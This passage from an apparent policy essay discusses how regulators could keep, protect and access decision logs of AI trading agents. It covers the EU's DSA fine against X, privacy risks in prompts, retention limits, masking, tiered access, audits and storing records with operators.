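Platforms have not always cooperated. On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X EUR 120 million, in its first decision that a company had broken the DSA. According to Pingen, the Commission found that X had sold "verified" blue checkmarks without properly checking who the buyers were, kept an inadequate archive of advertisements, and failed to give researchers effective access to public data under Article 40(12). The Commission objected in particular that X's terms banned researchers from collecting public data themselves. In February 2026, X said it had appealed to the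 General Court.

The fine came two years after the investigation began, and its grounds did not include X's implausible entries in the Transparency Database. It shows that violating a right of access can have consequences, but it came too late for researchers who wanted to study an election or a panic during those two years.

### What a stolen log would reveal

A decision record is more sensitive than an order record because it includes what the AI system read. The fund's record contains its price limit and the agent's stored notes. Retail customers may reveal much more about themselves because they instruct their agents in ordinary language. A customer who writes "sell enough by Friday to pay my divorce lawyer" has disclosed a divorce, which the order itself would not show. If an agent can also read its owner's email to look for bills, the log may contain other people's private messages.

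Trading firms raised similar fears about Regulation AT, and a later breach gave them some support. In September 2017 the SEC disclosed that hackers had broken into its filing system, EDGAR, in 2016 and might have traded on company news that was not yet public. Supervisors can misuse data as well. In its 2026 release, the SEC asks how to stop an official from searching the CAT for a particular person out of personal, competitive or political hostility.

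Retention limits are the simplest protection, since nobody can steal a deleted record, but they can also destroy evidence. US authorities charged Sarao almost five years after the flash crash, so a three-year limit like the one that now applies to the CAT would have removed his orders unless somebody had saved a copy. EU law requires order records to be kept for five years, whereas the minimum for high-risk systems under the AI Act is only six months. A short limit is safer for investigations if it stops running as soon as a supervisor opens a case or somebody complains. In the fund's case, the limit also has to last longer than the seal.

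**Masking** replaces names with codes. It works fairly well for trades, because names are in a separate field that software can remove. It is less reliable for prompts and messages, where a sentence about a divorce lawyer, for example, could identify the customer without a name. Even a masked trading record can identify someone. A person who knows that a neighbour bought 730 shares of a small company at 10:09 could find the neighbour's code and then read all the neighbour's other trades.

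**Tiered access** gives each reader only the data that reader needs. The CAT has role-based permissions, encryption and a record of who uses the data, and it bars commercial use except by exchanges using data they supplied themselves. Outsiders cannot easily judge how well these controls work, because the SEC has not decided whether to publish information about them. The DSA's tiers run from a public database to internal data for approved researchers. The X case shows that when the operator holds the data, access depends on the operator's cooperation. The append-only logs proposed for surveillance orders could also record each official search, so that an auditor could look for officials who searched without a case to justify it.

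**Independent auditors** let the public rely on records it can't read. The DSA requires very large platforms to pay for an independent audit every year, and the results are public, so outsiders can compare them. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 21 platforms and two search engines. The platform chooses and pays the auditor, who may be lenient in order to be hired again. Audits can also be slow. X's first audit was finished in August 2024, a month after the Commission issued preliminary findings against the company. The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack was much faster, though OpenAI set its scope.

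### Where to keep the records

Much of the cost and risk of the CAT comes from collecting everybody's data in one place. Decision records would not have to be stored that way. Suppose an agent's records average 50 kilobytes, or about 8,000 words, and a retail broker's customers use its tools 30 million times a day, the figure reported for Robinhood. The broker would produce about 1.5 terabytes a day. At a typical cloud price of $20 per terabyte per month, it would pay roughly $130,000 a year to store a full year of records. That is small for a large broker, although security, searching and staff would cost more.

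Keeping the records with the operators would prevent a hacker who breaks into the supervisor's systems from getting everyone's strategies and private messages at once. The supervisor would request records when it had a reason, as it now does with blue sheets. The main danger is that an operator could alter or delete a record before the request arrived. A daily commitment sent to the supervisor would expose any alteration, and a penalty for missing records would discourage deletion.

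Supervisors would still need some joined records to notice problems. They could collect short fields centrally, such as orders and model versions, and request long ones, such as the text each agent read, only for orders that look suspicious. Tessa and colleagues suggest a similar approach for the Transparency Database, in which platforms must always complete a small set of important fields and regulators check those fields for implausible values.
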